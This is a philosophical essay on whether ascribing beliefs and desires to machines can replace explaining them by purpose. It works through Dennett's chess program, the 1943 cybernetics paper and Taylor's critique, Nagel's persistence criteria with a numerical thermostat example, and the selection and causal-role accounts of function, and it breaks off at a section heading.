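# Can ascribing beliefs and desires to machines replace explaining them by purpose?

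## Two ways of explaining what a system does

A teleological explanation accounts for a thing, a part of it or its behaviour by the end it serves or is directed at. People explain hearts, knives and thermostats this way. An intentional explanation accounts for behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires that would make it reasonable, which is how people constantly explain one another. People use both kinds of explanation for machines. Engineers describe a computer program by what its parts are for, while its users often talk about what it knows and wants. Philosophers disagree about how the two kinds relate, and in particular about whether someone who had listed everything a machine believes and desires would still need to say what it is for.

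The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, drew the contrast using a chess-playing computer. Suppose the program castles: it moves its king two squares towards a rook and puts the rook on the king's other side, which usually shelters the king behind a row of pawns. A programmer who opens the code may point to a routine that lowers the score of every position in which the king is exposed, and say that the routine is there to protect the king. The opponent, who has never seen the code, says that the program castled because it thinks he will attack.

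The programmer explains a part by its purpose, using the notion of function, which Dennett calls "purpose-relative or teleological". Her explanation also allows predictions, because anyone who knows what each part is supposed to do can work out what the whole will do, assuming no part breaks down. Dennett's everyday example is the typewriter bell, which will ring as the carriage nears the margin if the machine is working.

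The opponent's explanation takes more steps. He credits the program with goals (checkmate, and meanwhile the safety of its own king), with constraints (the rules of chess) and with information about the position. Then he asks what the most rational move would be for a player with those goals and that information. The information may also be about him, and Dennett wonders whether the computer has information about his own inability to see four moves ahead. Dennett argues that it is a small step from there to calling the information beliefs and the goals desires. Neither explains much alone. Wanting to keep its king safe gives the program no reason to castle now rather than ten moves later unless it also expects an attack, and expecting an attack gives it no reason to castle if it doesn't mind losing.

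The sentence "it castled in order to protect its king" could belong to either explanation. In *Teleology*, Tugby counts phrases such as "in order to" and "for the sake of" as teleological because they connect a means with an end, and he applies them to bees that huddle for the sake of keeping warm. So one person may read the castling sentence as shorthand for a belief and a desire, and another as a report of what the move is directed at, with no mental state involved. Much of the dispute about replacement is over whether the second reading captures anything that the first misses.

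An old objection to teleology is that a goal lies in the future and so cannot cause what comes before it. Tugby replies that the goal need never be reached. A knife is sharp because its function is to cut, even if nobody ever cuts anything with it. The objection hardly applies to intentional explanation, since the belief and desire exist before the action they explain.

### Aboutness and intending

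"Intentional" is an unfortunate technical term here, meaning about or directed at something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow with arrows for different targets. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. His belief that the weather in South Bend is dreary is about South Bend, the blue stripe on his map is about a river, and the position of the needle on his fuel gauge is about the fuel in the tank. He also includes the name "Zeus", which purports to have a bearer but has none.

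Intending is much narrower than aboutness. An intention to castle is about a future move, but beliefs, hopes and fears are about things too. So the opponent who says "it thinks I will attack" has given an intentional explanation, even though thinking that somebody will attack is not intending anything. Dennett capitalized "Intentional" to distinguish aboutness from intending. Many philosophers call the fuel gauge's aboutness derived, because it depends on drivers who read the needle as standing for fuel, and contrast it with the original aboutness of a thought, which needs no reader. They disagree about which kind a chess program's "beliefs" have.

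### Goals, functions and purposes

Tugby treats goals, functions and purposes as related but warns against using the words interchangeably, and the chess program shows why.

Behaviour is goal-directed, in the sense used here, when it reaches or keeps one outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances. A thermostat brings a room back to the same temperature after somebody opens a window. A chess program works towards checkmate from many different openings and adjusts its moves to the opponent's replies. An observer can discover this by watching games, without seeing the code. The observer is not thereby claiming that the program is a purposeful agent. Tugby notes that scientists who describe goal-directed systems do not imply that all of them are purposeful agents.

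A function belongs to a part or a device and is what that item is for, as opposed to whatever else it happens to do. The king-safety routine also uses electricity and warms the processor, but neither is its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* gives the example of noses, which support glasses very well but only by accident. A part can also have a function and fail to perform it. If a bug makes the routine count the wrong side's pawns, it protects the king badly, so it is defective. The routine that draws the clock on the screen does not protect the king either, but this is not a defect because protecting the king is not its function.

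A program's maker can also have a purpose for it. The firm that sells the program may want it to teach beginners to play better, even though the program's behaviour is directed at checkmating them. Someone who asks what the program is "for" might be asking about any of these, and a correct answer to one question can be a wrong answer to another.

An artefact can also have a function that no maker gave it. In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) discuss Dennett's example of an old-fashioned iron that someone buys as a doorstop, and add their own example of a light switch whose spark sets off a gas explosion. Engineers who investigate may well conclude that the switch functioned as a detonator. Nobody designed it to be one, and Vermaas and colleagues plausibly say that detonation was not its proper engineering function. They conclude that people describe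 artefacts in two ways. Sometimes the describer assumes a designer who had beliefs and goals and assigned the functions. At other times the describer assigns them herself, relative to her own goals and values, so the description still depends on a mind, though not a designer's.

The purposes of the doorstop and the teaching program are derived, meaning that they come from users or makers. Organisms, however, appear to have an intrinsic purpose, one that belongs to the organism itself. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces this distinction through the twentieth century.

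### Two marks of intentional explanation

An explanation by belief can be good even when the belief is false. Suppose the opponent moved his knight towards the king as a bluff and never meant to attack. "It thinks I will attack, so it castles" still explains the castling well. Dennett allows for this from the start, since the information that the opponent ascribes to the computer includes misinformation. Explanations by function also allow for failure, but apparently not for error. A heart that stops pumping has failed at what it is for, but it was not mistaken, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a heart is not about anything. Philosophers still dispute whether error is at bottom a special case of malfunction. The same entry reports the philosopher Tyler Burge's view that equating the two is a deep mistake, because falling short of a biological function is a practical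 failure, while falsity is a failure to represent things correctly.

Desires can go unsatisfied, but they cannot be false. The entry uses an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper and a detective may have identical grocery lists, but the shopper's list is a set of instructions, while the detective's is a record of what went into the bag. If the list and the bag's contents don't match, the shopper has to change the contents, while the detective has to change the list. Desires are like the shopper's list and beliefs are like the detective's, which is why an intentional explanation needs both a desire and a belief.

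The second mark is that a true report of a belief can become false when one name is swapped for another name of the same thing. A report of a kick stays true after such a swap. If Jacques Chirac kicked Lionel Jospin, and Jospin was the prime minister, then Chirac kicked the prime minister. But in the encyclopedia's example of belief, Ava sees a planet and believes that Hesperus is shining. Phosphorus is the same planet, but she thinks the name belongs to another one, so she does not believe that Phosphorus is shining. Likewise, suppose the chess program "thinks" its rook in the corner is safe, and this rook is in fact the piece it will lose in four moves. It does not follow that the program thinks the piece it will lose in four moves is safe. An ascription of belief has to capture how the believer takes things to be, which a correct description from outside may get wrong.

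In 1971 Dennett was content to let the swapping test settle whether a way of talking is intentional, though he granted that the approach was "apparently slapdash". The test is a useful sign but a poor definition, and Speaks gives counterexamples in both directions. "The thick blue line on my map represents the St. Joseph River" ascribes aboutness, yet it seems to stay true when one name for the river is swapped for another. Swapping can also make a sentence false when the sentence has nothing to do with anyone's thoughts. All and only creatures with hearts have kidneys, but it is true that mammals run a greater risk of heart failure than flatworms because they have hearts, and false that they run it because they have kidneys. Teleological explanations can be sensitive to swapping too. The routine is there to protect the king, which is currently the piece on g8, but it would be odd to say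 that the routine is there to protect the piece on g8. So the swapping test does not cleanly separate the programmer's explanation from the opponent's, and the possibility of false belief looks like the better guide.

### What "replace" could mean

The claim that intentional explanation can replace teleological explanation has at least three readings, and it is easy to argue for one and then assume another.

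On the weakest reading, ascribing beliefs and desires to a machine lets us predict its behavior as well as knowing what its parts are for. Dennett argued for something like this. He wrote that the best chess computers had already become too complex for their own designers to predict from the design, and that an opponent did better to ask what the most rational move would be. He called this approach the intentional stance, and added that the predictions are the same whether the ascribed states are called beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". But even on this reading, ascribing beliefs and desires can replace explaining by purpose only for some jobs. Dennett recommended the intentional stance to the opponent. Someone redesigning the program still needs to know what its parts are for, and someone repairing the computer may have to fall back on physics.

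On a stronger reading, purpose is defined in terms of beliefs and desires. To say that the program has checkmate as its purpose would mean only that a desire for checkmate, together with suitable beliefs, explains its moves. Successful prediction does not establish this definition. Hearts have functions but no beliefs, so the definition would have to refer to someone else's beliefs and desires or treat the heart's function as a manner of speaking. The definition may also be circular. In a later statement of his method, which Vermaas and colleagues quote, Dennett has the interpreter work out what a system ought to believe "given its place in the world and its purpose". An interpreter who needs the purpose to find the beliefs can hardly use those beliefs to define purpose.

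On the third reading, the question is whether any further fact about purpose remains once we have made every true ascription of belief and desire. The opponent's account of the castling, however complete, concerns the game and does not explain why the routine is in the code. One could add that the programmer wanted the king safe and believed the routine would help. That may fully explain this routine, though in other cases a fact about purpose may remain. Lavazza, in *Human Beings and Robots*, grants that a smart robot shows intentionality but treats it as a separate question what kind of purposes artificial intelligence may set itself.

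The answer may depend on how the question is read. Someone could accept the predictions made by ascribing beliefs and desires to a machine but reject a definition of purpose in those terms. Someone else could deny that there are any facts about purpose, which would leave nothing to explain even without a definition.

### Which comes first

A question about the order of explanation underlies the second and third readings. Purpose may depend on minds, so that nothing has a purpose unless some thinking being designs it, uses it or regards it as having one. Or minds may depend on purpose, so that a state is a belief about an attack partly because of what that state, or the mechanism that produces it, is for. Or neither may come first, in which case nobody can fully understand either without some grasp of the other.

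According to Vermaas and colleagues, Jerry Fodor and Matthew Ratcliffe put beliefs and desires before design, since they hold that the notion of design presupposes a designer with a mind. Ruth Millikan puts design first, since she holds that predictions from rationality need the backing of design, which may come from natural selection. Writers on biology use a related pair of labels, which also appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Teleomentalism covers views that make talk of purpose depend on mental notions, and teleonaturalism covers views that explain it without them. If beliefs and desires come first, defining purpose by them at least starts from the more basic notion. If design comes first, the definition is circular. If neither comes first, beliefs and desires may help explain purpose but cannot replace it.

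## Goal-directed behaviour: purpose as control by feedback

One way to keep purpose independent of beliefs and desires is to define it by behaviour alone. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) tried to do this for machines and animals together. Rosenblueth was a physiologist. Wiener, a mathematician, and Bigelow, an engineer, had been working on the aiming of anti-aircraft guns. Their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Nahas estimates that it is now the most cited modern work on teleology.

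### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object without looking inside it. They consider only its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that modifies it. They define behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. They then divide behaviour into two classes, divide the class that interests them in two, and so on.

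The first division is by source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, which it may have stored earlier, and passive otherwise. The flight of a thrown stone is passive, and so is that of a soaring bird, which controls energy that remains outside it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they think voluntary action shows that purpose is real. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose of bringing the glass to her mouth, not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically.

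Purposeful behaviour can be divided into behaviour with and without feedback. A frog strikes at a fly too fast for signals from the fly to alter the strike. Likewise, an engineer can set a machine to hit a lamp even if the machine cannot sense light. In other cases there is feedback, which means that signals from the goal modify the movement while it is under way. The feedback has to be negative, so that it reduces the error. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains this with a toilet tank. When the water is low, a float drops and opens a valve, and the incoming water raises the float until the valve shuts. Positive feedback drives a system to extremes, as when a microphone too close to a loudspeaker produces a howl.

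The last division is by prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful behaviour "teleological" only when it is controlled by its own error, the difference between the object's present state and the final state that counts as its purpose. By this definition, teleological behaviour means behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The future does not have to act on the present, because the signals that correct the movement arrive before the correction.

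The paper also claims that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is hard to reconcile with the frog example. Nahas suggests a charitable reading in which a signal from the goal only starts the frog's strike, while continuous signals guide teleological behaviour until it ends.

The examples of machines are clearer. A roulette wheel is designed to behave purposelessly. A clock is designed with a purpose, but its movement tends towards no final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, yet someone can fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how it performs. A torpedo that seeks its target counts as goal-directed, and Rosenblueth and colleagues call it "intrinsically purposeful". They therefore separate goal-directedness from function, since the clock has a function but no goal. But the word "intrinsically" is misleading, because it means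 that seeking the goal is part of how the torpedo performs. The torpedo's purpose may still be entirely the navy's, a complaint that the philosopher Hans Jonas and others later made against cybernetics as a whole.

The idea also led Rosenblueth and colleagues to propose that the main function of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. If a machine that tracks a moving light overshoots and then corrects too strongly, it swings more and more widely and misses. Patients with disease of the cerebellum do something very similar. When a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The similarity is decent evidence that people carry out some of their purposes by feedback, but much weaker evidence that having a purpose consists in feedback.

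### The exchange of 1950

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* printed the American philosopher Richard Taylor's attack on the paper, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) complained that the definitions admit too much. On the 1943 definition, a static object "behaves" if the things around it are moving. And since Rosenblueth and colleagues never define "correlation", he takes it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relation. Even a clockwork toy that runs down beside a table leg has supplied its own energy and reached a final condition in a definite spatial relation to another object. The toy's behaviour is not teleological in the 1943 sense, because no feedback guides it. But only the phrase "may be interpreted as directed" keeps it from being purposeful, and that phrase itself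 needed explaining.

Critics also pointed out that the goal may not exist. Suppose somebody goes to the kitchen for an apple and there are none left. There is no apple for her to reach a correlation with or receive signals from, yet her trip is just as purposeful as if there had been one.

The most lasting objection concerns how to tell which outcome is the goal. When a torpedo hits a ship, it touches the hull, silences the propellers and destroys itself, and all of these are final conditions. Most people would readily say that the ship was the goal because they know what navies use torpedoes for. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

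Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in turn that Taylor had offered no account of purpose himself. Their best-known argument, which *The Engineering of Purpose* reprints, is about a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. The argument is hard to dispute when applied to the swerving and accelerating, because both cars do the same things. But the example stipulates the purpose at the start. An observer who saw only the behaviour would still have to rule out that the car was meant to stop just short of the man and frighten him.

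They also widened the classification. According to Nahas, the reply counts some passive behaviour as purposeful, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This seems like the wrong direction, because the roulette wheel was their model of purposelessness in 1943, and now it counts as purposeful if a piece of lead is added.

In his rejoinder Taylor granted that they had removed some of the difficulties, but he thought the fundamental ones remained. He noted that an agent does not have to watch her own behaviour to know her purpose. He then gave the account they had asked for, on which purposeful behaviour involves a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief may be tacit. A man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it.

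So Taylor defined purpose in terms of belief and desire, which is the stronger kind of replacement. His definition handles the missing apple, since the woman believes there are apples in the kitchen. It also means that a torpedo has no purpose of its own unless it has beliefs and desires, which Rosenblueth and Wiener would hardly have accepted as a starting point. Taylor added that their thesis was old. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed a nearly identical view in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples. Perry's provisional definition in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* was closer to Taylor's. It counts an action as purposive when the action is determined by its agreement with the agent's expectation.

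### Persistence and plasticity

Later defenders of the behavioural approach tried to define more exactly what pattern of behaviour counts as pursuing a goal. The most influential was the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who returned to the question in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977). Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out Nagel's two criteria, plasticity and persistence, and then attacks them. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever threatens to prevent the state. Bedau's example is a mammal's blood, which stays about 90 per cent water. When the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until the concentration returns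 to its earlier level.

These criteria mostly answer the objection about the missing goal, because they concern what a system would do. A torpedo fired into an empty sea is still directed at ships, since it would turn towards a ship from any bearing if one were there. The case of the apple is similar. A person looking for the largest prime number is a harder case, because no such number could exist, so her search could not reach it under any circumstances. Taylor's appeal to belief explains her search much better.

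The criteria also exclude the clockwork toy, because where it stops depends on where it starts. But they admit a marble in a bowl, which nobody thinks has a goal. The marble returns to the bottom from any side and after any push, so it is both plastic and persistent. Nagel accepted that without some further condition nearly every process would count as goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous. Bedau rejects one possible condition, that somebody must take an interest in the state the system tends towards, because there are surely undiscovered living things whose goals interest no one, and because caring where a marble ends up does not give it a goal.

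Nagel's further condition was that the variables governing the system must be independent of each other. Bedau considers several versions of this condition, mostly by modifying a pendulum to meet them. A pendulum whose weight hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature has two independent variables, and one with a steel weight above a magnet has two independent restoring forces, but neither pendulum has a goal.

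In Nagel's last version, the balance between disturbance and correction must come from how the system is built, not simply from the laws of nature. He had in mind James Watt's governor for steam engines, in which two spinning weights fly outwards as the engine speeds up, reducing the flow of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the weights. Bedau answers that the same is true of the bowl, because if someone shatters it, nothing brings the marble back.

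Bedau traces the failure to the attempt to describe goals without mentioning value. But the original 1943 rule does better here than Nagel's. It required the object to supply the energy for its behaviour, and a marble rolls back using only the energy of the push. Rosenblueth and Wiener dropped that requirement when they counted the compass as purposeful. They may have had a good reason, since the rule also excluded the soaring bird, which might well be looking for food.

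None of this helps much with Taylor's question about which outcome is the goal. If two quantities always change together, a system that persistently restores one also restores the other. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that Taylor and other critics had mainly attacked the refusal to look inside the system and the choice of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. But feedback corrects an error in some particular quantity, so describing a system as controlled by feedback already assumes an answer to Taylor's question.

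### A thermostat with numbers

A room's thermostat has a set point of 20 °C and a switching band of one degree, so it turns the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C. Suppose it is 5 °C outside, the room loses 0.2 °C an hour for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and the heater adds 6 °C an hour. At 20 °C the room loses 0.2 × 15, or 3 °C an hour, so it warms by about 3 °C an hour with the heater on and cools at about the same rate with it off. It takes about 20 minutes to cross the band in either direction, and the heater runs half the time.

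Now somebody opens a window slightly, and the rate of loss rises from 0.2 to 0.3. At 20 °C the room loses 4.5 °C an hour. With the heater on, it gains only 1.5 °C an hour and takes 40 minutes to cross the band. With the heater off, it cools across the band in about 13 minutes. The heater now runs three quarters of the time, and the room stays between the same limits as before. If the window is wide open and the rate of loss is 0.6, the heater cannot keep the room within those limits even by running continuously. The room settles at 15 °C, where the loss of 0.6 × 10 equals the 6 °C an hour the heater supplies. Nagel allows for such failures with the phrase "within limits".

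The thermostat keeps the room at about 20 °C. A strip made of two metals works its switch, bending as it warms because the metals expand by different amounts. Suppose the strip's free end moves 0.1 mm per degree. While the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, the end stays within 0.05 mm of its position at 20 °C. "It keeps the room at 20 °C" and "it keeps the metal strip in one position" therefore fit everything that has happened so far equally well. Even when the window was wide open, the thermostat missed both goals together, with the room 5 °C too cold and the strip 0.5 mm out of position.

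To separate them, someone can put a lamp beside the thermostat to keep its strip 3 °C warmer than the room. At first the strip is at 23 °C, its end is 0.3 mm past the mark, and the heater stays off. The room cools for a little over an hour until it reaches 17 °C, when the strip is at 20 °C and its end is back at the mark. The room then varies between 16.5 and 17.5 °C, about 3 °C colder than before the lamp was added, while the end of the strip stays close to the mark, as it did before.

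This is what we would expect on Yin's account. *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs, and the strip is the thermostat's input. The test also partly answers Taylor, because an experimenter who doesn't know what anybody wants can still use it to find out which of two quantities the device holds steady.

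However, the test only decides between candidate goals that someone has thought to separate. If the experimenter turns the dial to move the electrical contact, the strip settles in a new position. So "keeps the strip in one position" was not quite right either, and "keeps the strip close to the contact" is a better description. With each test of this kind, the description of the supposed goal refers more to the mechanism and less to anything the owner cares about.

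The test also doesn't settle whether the thermostat with the lamp beside it is working badly. If its goal is to keep the strip near the contact, it is working perfectly well in a room at 17 °C. But given what its owner bought it for, she is right to say that something has gone wrong. Bedau points out the general problem that a defective system would count as directed at the wrong goal, because it is plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. Calling that state wrong requires a standard that the behaviour doesn't supply, which in the thermostat's case is the owner's purpose.

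Even if we follow Dennett in ascribing beliefs and desires to thermostats, doing so does not settle which goal a thermostat has. It may want the room to be at 20 °C and falsely believe that it is, or it may want the strip to be near the contact and correctly believe that it is. Either combination makes it reasonable to leave the heater off.

A more elaborate device would narrow the choice. Suppose there are three sensors in different corners and the heater follows the middle reading. Warming one sensor by 3 °C now makes no difference, since the other two still read 20 °C and the room stays there. This makes it more natural to say that the device's goal concerns the room rather than any particular strip. But if an experimenter warms all three sensors by 3 °C, the room will again settle at 17 °C, so the inward description, now about the middle reading, is still possible, though more contrived.

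### Aboutness as regulation

*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* (2025) extends the cybernetic account from purpose to aboutness. In this view, regulation comes first, whereas a system is usually thought to represent the world and then act on what it represents. A state is about temperature only because adjusting it helps keep the system within its "viability set", the range of conditions the system has to stay within. Representations, if there are any, are tools for regulating better. If this is correct, belief depends on goal-directedness, so intentional explanation would be built on teleological explanation and could not replace it.

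The proposal sets six conditions. The system must maintain its own organization, use error signals, have variables whose stability counts as success for it, respond suitably across varied circumstances, use experience to change how it regulates, and have enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. The proposal's term for the fifth condition is "plasticity", which here means learning and is a stronger requirement than Nagel's.

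The thermostat clearly meets the second condition but fails the first and fifth, because it neither maintains itself nor learns. It does better on the fourth than one might think, because it ran the heater half the time with the window shut and three quarters of the time with the window slightly open. It does poorly on the sixth, because if it is 28 °C outside, it can only leave the heater off.

*Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems* gives two conflicting accounts of the thermostat. It first lists the thermostat as the simplest form of regulatory intentionality, with an "extremely thin" aboutness restricted to the quantity it stabilizes. Then, in answering the objection that this makes aboutness trivial, it excludes thermostats because they lack plasticity, sufficient variety and sensitivity to circumstances. That answer requires the six conditions to be necessary, and if they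 are, the thermostat has no aboutness at all.

The third condition is a bigger problem for the thermostat than its lack of learning. The thermostat could go on switching for years in a room at 17 °C without harm, so its own viability does not depend on the room's temperature. The proposal also allows viability sets that belong to a task, and the rewards used to train some AI systems are one way to specify them. But the householder sets the thermostat's task, which brings back the human purposes that Taylor objected to.

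It is also unclear how much the proposal is meant to establish. At one point it denies that regulation is intentionality and offers only a model of how systems behave as if they were about something, but its conclusion claims "minimal forms of genuine intentionality". The weaker claim leaves aboutness unexplained, while defending the stronger one requires an account of what the bending of the thermostat's strip is about. Adding the ability to learn would not settle that. A thermostat that learned to anticipate cold nights could still be warmed by a nearby lamp, and we would still have to ask whether it was wrong about the room's temperature or right about the strip's.

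## Function, and the attempt to explain aboutness by it

The thermostat with a lamp beside it keeps its strip at a steady temperature but leaves the room cold. Whether it is working badly depends on what it is for. Its behaviour doesn't settle that, but an account of function is supposed to. Tugby thinks such an account should distinguish functions from accidental effects, and malfunctioning from never having had the function. The heart is the usual test case, because it makes a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, and because some hearts cannot pump.

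Much of the debate about function since the 1970s has been between two accounts. On the selection account, the heart's function is the effect that explains why there are hearts. On the causal-role account, its function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the body that we want to explain.

### Being there because of an effect

The American philosopher Larry Wright published the first developed defence of the selection account in 1973. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate and describes much of the later literature as refining his idea, even where its writers resist that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* takes this formula from Wright: X has the function Z just in case X's being there results in Z, and X is there because it does Z. Windscreen wipers, an example from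 *Function and Teleology*, fit the formula because they clear water from the windscreen and the manufacturer put them on the car for that reason. Wright wanted the formula to cover organs as well as artefacts, and to suit believers in divine creation as well as Darwinians, so he didn't specify how the effect has to explain the thing's presence.

This made the formula too broad. Suppose a man grips a pole and a current running through him prevents him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and he is still holding on because it does. The formula therefore implies that letting the current through is the function of his grip. Wright conceded the point and later required the effect to be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect. The formula was also too strict. If pumping has to result from the heart's being there, a heart that cannot pump does not have the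 function of pumping, and so cannot be failing at it.

Later writers dropped the requirement that the item itself produce the effect, and named selection as the process that explains its presence. Buller's *Etiological theories* gives a standard formulation, where "etiological" refers to a thing's causal history. A present instance of a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in evolution, the trait was selected over alternatives because it had produced effects of that type. Such an effect is called a proper function, a term associated with the American philosopher Ruth Millikan. So the function of a baby's heart depends on what its ancestors' hearts did. Those hearts made a thumping sound as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping helped the ancestors survive and reproduce.

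One objection is that William Harvey announced the heart's function in 1616 without knowing about natural selection. Millikan and the philosopher Karen Neander reply that they are not analysing what ordinary speakers mean by "function". Harvey could be right about what hearts are for without knowing what makes it so, just as people could recognize water before anyone knew its chemistry.

Defining function by history can also assign an organ a function it no longer has. Selection favoured the forelimbs of the penguin's ancestors because they were good for flying, but nobody thinks that flippers are for flying. Some defenders therefore count only recent selection. This is a sensible repair, but it leaves open how recent the selection must be, and whether a trait keeps its function if it stops varying and so is no longer under selection. One proposal is that such a trait keeps its function as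 long as it remains useful.

### Contributing to a capacity

Cummins (1975) argued in *Functional Analysis* that the selection account began from a mistake. Its defenders want an organ's function to explain why the organ is there, and he thought such explanations work only for artefacts. For example, a sundial has a pointer because the pointer's shadow shows the time. But this explains why the pointer is there only because somebody put it there, believing that it would cast such a shadow. If the "pointer" is a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, the explanation is false, even if local people have told the time by it for centuries and telling the time is now its function.

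If Cummins is right about the sundial, explaining an artefact's presence by its purpose is shorthand for explaining it by the maker's beliefs and desires. On his account, the pointer is there because of what its maker believed about the shadow, and the shadow itself plays no causal part. Hearts have no maker whose beliefs could explain their presence in this way.

Cummins also denies that natural selection can take the maker's place. An organism has an organ because it inherited a genetic plan for one. Mutations alter such plans regardless of what the resulting organ will do, and selection can only weed out bad plans. For example, the contractile vacuole gets rid of excess water in single-celled organisms living in fresh water. Some marine species also have one, although their problem is too little water. Since the vacuole's presence almost certainly has the same explanation in both groups,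 he concludes that what it does cannot be part of the explanation.

The argument is stronger about how a trait first appears than about why it is common now. Cummins allows that the vacuole's function may help to explain why there are still organisms with vacuoles, which is close to what *Function and Teleology* claims about hearts. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* explains his central point by noting that a structure has to exist before it can perform its function. This is true of each heart, but the hearts of a baby's ancestors existed before the baby's did, and if they hadn't pumped there would be no baby. The marine vacuoles may have lost the function, like the penguin's flippers.

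The constructive half of Cummins's paper has held up better than the critical half. He argues that scientists mostly use functions to explain how a system does something, by breaking its capacity down into the simpler capacities of its parts. His model is an assembly line, which can produce a car, say, because each worker can do one task and the tasks are done in the right order. A worker may also be able to sing, but his function on the line is the task that helps explain how the car gets built.

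A part x of a system s has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of s's capacity to do G, if x can do F in s and the analysis correctly explains s's capacity to do G partly by x's ability to do F. Relative to an analysis of how the body transports food, oxygen and waste, for example, the heart's function is to pump. A function in this sense doesn't depend on the part's history or on any benefit it brings. Cummins thinks that pigeons' wings would still have the function of enabling flight even if flying had begun to harm the species.

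The relativity is harmless as long as everybody has the same capacity in mind. But the function of a chess program's king-safety routine is to protect the king if we are analyzing the program's capacity to win games, and to make the processor work if we are analyzing the computer's capacity to warm a small office. The account therefore needs a way to rule out silly analyses.

### Heart sounds and a malformed heart

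Cummins himself considers a silly analysis, in which the heart's beating at various rates explains how the circulatory system can make a throbbing noise at various speeds. Everything in this analysis is true, which raises the question of whether throbbing is the heart's function. He answers that some analyses are much more worth giving than others. An analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, so that the way the parts work together explains most of what the whole can do. Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on every count. He admits that this makes function a matter of degree, which some people will find disappointing.

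So on the causal-role account, calling thumping a function of the heart is strained, but not exactly false. Cummins grants that it would sound natural if psychologists found some mental capacity that depended on the thumping. On the selection account it is false, because thumping is not why hearts spread. A doctor with a stethoscope may save somebody's life by listening to the thumping, but that does not make it the heart's function, because hearts existed long before doctors.

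The malformed heart is a more serious problem for the causal-role account. Suppose a baby is born with a heart that cannot pump. Cummins requires that a part be able to perform its function, so pumping is not this heart's function. It isn't the liver's function either, and the account gives no reason to call the heart defective and the liver healthy when neither can pump. In a note, he concedes that people say a device's function is to prevent accidents even when it cannot prevent any, but he attributes this to the designer's intentions and sets such cases aside.

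On the selection account, the baby's heart has the function of pumping because pumping is why earlier hearts spread. It malfunctions in that it belongs to a type with this function but cannot perform it. A malfunction differs from a failure due to bad circumstances. If a man has lost most of his blood, his heart may fail to circulate enough even if nothing is wrong with the heart itself.

Critics suspect that this account is circular. The baby's organ gets its function from being a heart, but if hearts are by definition organs with the function of pumping, we must know its function before we can call it a heart. Neander and the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg answer that biologists can first trace the organ's line of descent and then divide the line wherever selection for a given effect starts or stops. The baby's heart falls within the stretch in which there was selection for pumping, and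 biologists can place it there without first knowing its function.

Defenders of the causal-role account have two main replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some deny that biology needs a notion of malfunction, which is hard to reconcile with the practice of medicine. Others say that a malfunctioning organ is one that works in a statistically unusual way. But then if a disease ruined most people's hearts, those hearts would not count as malfunctioning. Averaging over many generations would help, but it would reintroduce history into the account.

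None of this implies that anyone ought to do anything about a malfunction. A tapeworm's hooks are defective if they cannot do what helped earlier hooks spread, but this standard is a fact about the past and gives no one a reason to mend them. It seems to be enough for Tugby's purposes, although he prefers an account on which an item performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system that contains it. His account would cover items with no history of selection, but it first requires an answer to Taylor's question about which outcome is the goal.

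The selection and causal-role accounts are less opposed than they look. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* proposes keeping Cummins's style of analysis and adding a historical constraint. A surgeon plausibly needs both accounts, the causal-role account to work out how the heart moves blood and the selection account to tell which hearts need surgery. But only the selection account makes sense of failure to perform a function, which is why philosophers have used it to explain aboutness.

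### From function to aboutness

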